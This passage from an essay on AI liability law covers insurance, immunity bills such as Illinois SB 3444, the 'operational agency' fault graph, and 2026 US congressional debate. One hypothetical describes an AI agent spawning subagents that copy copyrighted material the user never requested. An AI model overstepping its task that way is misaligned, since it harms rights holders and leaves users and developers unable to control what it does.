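Strict liability does not help much if the defendant has too little money to pay for the harm. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets sells software for warehouse robots. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a flaw will injure dozens of people and cause $50 million in losses, so the expected harm is $500,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000.

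The safeguard is worth its $200,000 cost, since it prevents $450,000 of expected harm. But the start-up can never lose more than its $5 million, so its expected liability is only $50,000 a year without the safeguard and $5,000 with it. It would spend $200,000 to save $45,000, so it does better to take the risk. If the accident happens, the victims receive ten cents for every dollar they lost.

Now suppose that the law requires the start-up to insure itself for the full $50 million, and that the insurer charges exactly the expected loss:

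| Rule | Yearly cost without safeguard | Yearly cost with safeguard | Paid to victims after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability only | $50,000 | $205,000 | $5 million |
| Strict liability and insurance | $500,000 | $250,000 | $50 million |

With insurance, the start-up saves money by buying the safeguard, and the victims get full compensation. For physical injuries, this combination comes closest to meeting all four aims.

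The weakness of relying on insurance is that the insurer has to know how dangerous the software is. If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works, it will charge the same price with or without it, and the start-up will again have no reason to buy the safeguard. Insurers have many years of records on car crashes but few on AI agents. A flaw in one popular AI model could also cause thousands of accidents at once, which might bankrupt an insurer that expected them to happen separately.

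Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle compensates people injured while the vehicle is driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was at fault. For disasters too large for one insurer, American nuclear law offers a model. Reactor operators must buy insurance and also contribute to a shared pool if any of them has an accident that costs more than its insurance covers. In return, the law caps their total liability, which leaves the risk of a larger disaster with victims or taxpayers.

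A compensation fund can also pay victims when nobody can find the wrongdoer, as the UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau does for victims of hit-and-run drivers. But if every AI company paid the same amount into a fund, however careful or careless it was, the fund would give companies little reason to improve safety.

### Immunity in exchange for safety measures

A legislature could instead protect developers that take specified precautions. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do this for the largest disasters. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and by April it was before a state senate committee.

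Fortune (2026) reports that the bill covers the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage of more than $1 billion, including cases where AI helps someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, writes that a developer would qualify for its protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

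OpenAI supports the bill. Anthropic opposes it, and Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Fortune reports.

The best argument for such a deal is that no company could pay for the worst disasters, so the public may gain more from precautions than from a right to sue afterwards. However, publishing a safety report costs little and does not prove that the company follows it. The bill would also protect a developer that was careless but not reckless. Oddly, such a developer could be liable for injuring 99 people but not for injuring 100. A better deal would require an outside check of the precautions and insurance for the victims.

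### Tracing the harm back to people

Mukherjee and Chang propose examining an AI system for evidence against the humans behind it, a method they call "operational agency." Investigators would also draw a graph showing how the developer, the companies that adapted or deployed the system, the user and the AI each contributed to the harm.

In one example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and the developer can say that the product has many lawful uses. Under operational agency, a court could ask who rewarded the agent for collecting as much data as possible, who left out a check on copyright, and whether the user saw what was happening and let it continue.

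Using a graph to find who was at fault would be fairer than picking the person nearest to the harm, and it might encourage companies to keep good records. But a graph can only reveal fault that exists, so it wouldn't help the victim if everyone acted reasonably. The analysis would also be too expensive for many ordinary claims.

### Legal status or punishment for AI

Other scholars would make the AI itself liable. Krook objects that it is unclear what a court would punish. If the court banned one copy of an AI agent, the user could open a new account and start another. If it banned the whole model, it would also shut down many copies that had caused no harm. AI agents also feel no guilt, so it is doubtful that punishment would deter them.

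A more practical idea is the "algorithmic corporation", which Krook takes from three American scholars. All of a user's AI agents would belong to a single legal entity that could own money, make contracts and pay fines. Victims could then sue the entity without working out which agent had harmed them.

Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar arrangement in ancient Rome. An enslaved person could trade with a fund that the master provided. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but his liability for other transactions could be limited to the fund's value.

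The danger in both arrangements is that the person in charge decides how much money to put at risk. A user could put $100 into an algorithmic corporation, let its agents take large risks, and lose only that $100 if they caused $1 million of damage. The law could require each corporation to carry insurance, but then the victims' protection would come from the insurance, which the law could require the user to buy instead.

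### The American argument over a liability exemption

In September 2026 these questions became part of a public argument between the US government and the leading AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. In it, according to *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026), he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked on voluntary standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the plan.

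On 15 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the companies were asking for "a liability exemption" and that Congress should refuse. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators liable for what they build. A few days later he told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

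Bessent seems to have combined two different requests. Amodei's waiver concerned conversations between competitors, which antitrust law can restrict. Felstead had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The waiver would not stop an injured person from suing. The Illinois bill would, but Anthropic opposed it, so Bessent's accusation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic.

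Bessent also overstated what liability can do. As the start-up example shows, liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets. He was responding to a researcher's warning of a possible 10% chance of human extinction, after which no lawsuit would be possible.

President Trump has resisted new rules. Pringle reports that he argued the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, AI executives at the White House signed a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Tucker compares the coming fight to the one over Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

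Republicans in Congress are divided. Senator Josh Hawley told the hearing on 30 September that AI agents are products and that anyone who makes one recklessly should be responsible for the damage. He wants developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill Hawley introduced with the Democrat Chris Murphy would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents. At the same hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China.

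Recklessness is a demanding standard for civil claims, since victims can often already sue for ordinary carelessness. Hawley's earlier bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would help them more. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring federal product liability claims. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue. Developers could be liable on grounds including defective design and failure to warn.

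In October Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, released a draft of another bill, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. These could include people who never used the AI, like the stranger in example B.

Senate negotiators have discussed a different approach, in which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Most claims for carelessness and defective products depend on state law. If the final wording displaced those claims and gave victims no federal claim instead, it would come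 close to the exemption that Bessent told Congress to refuse.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation on company liability and independent testing. Trump could veto it, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.
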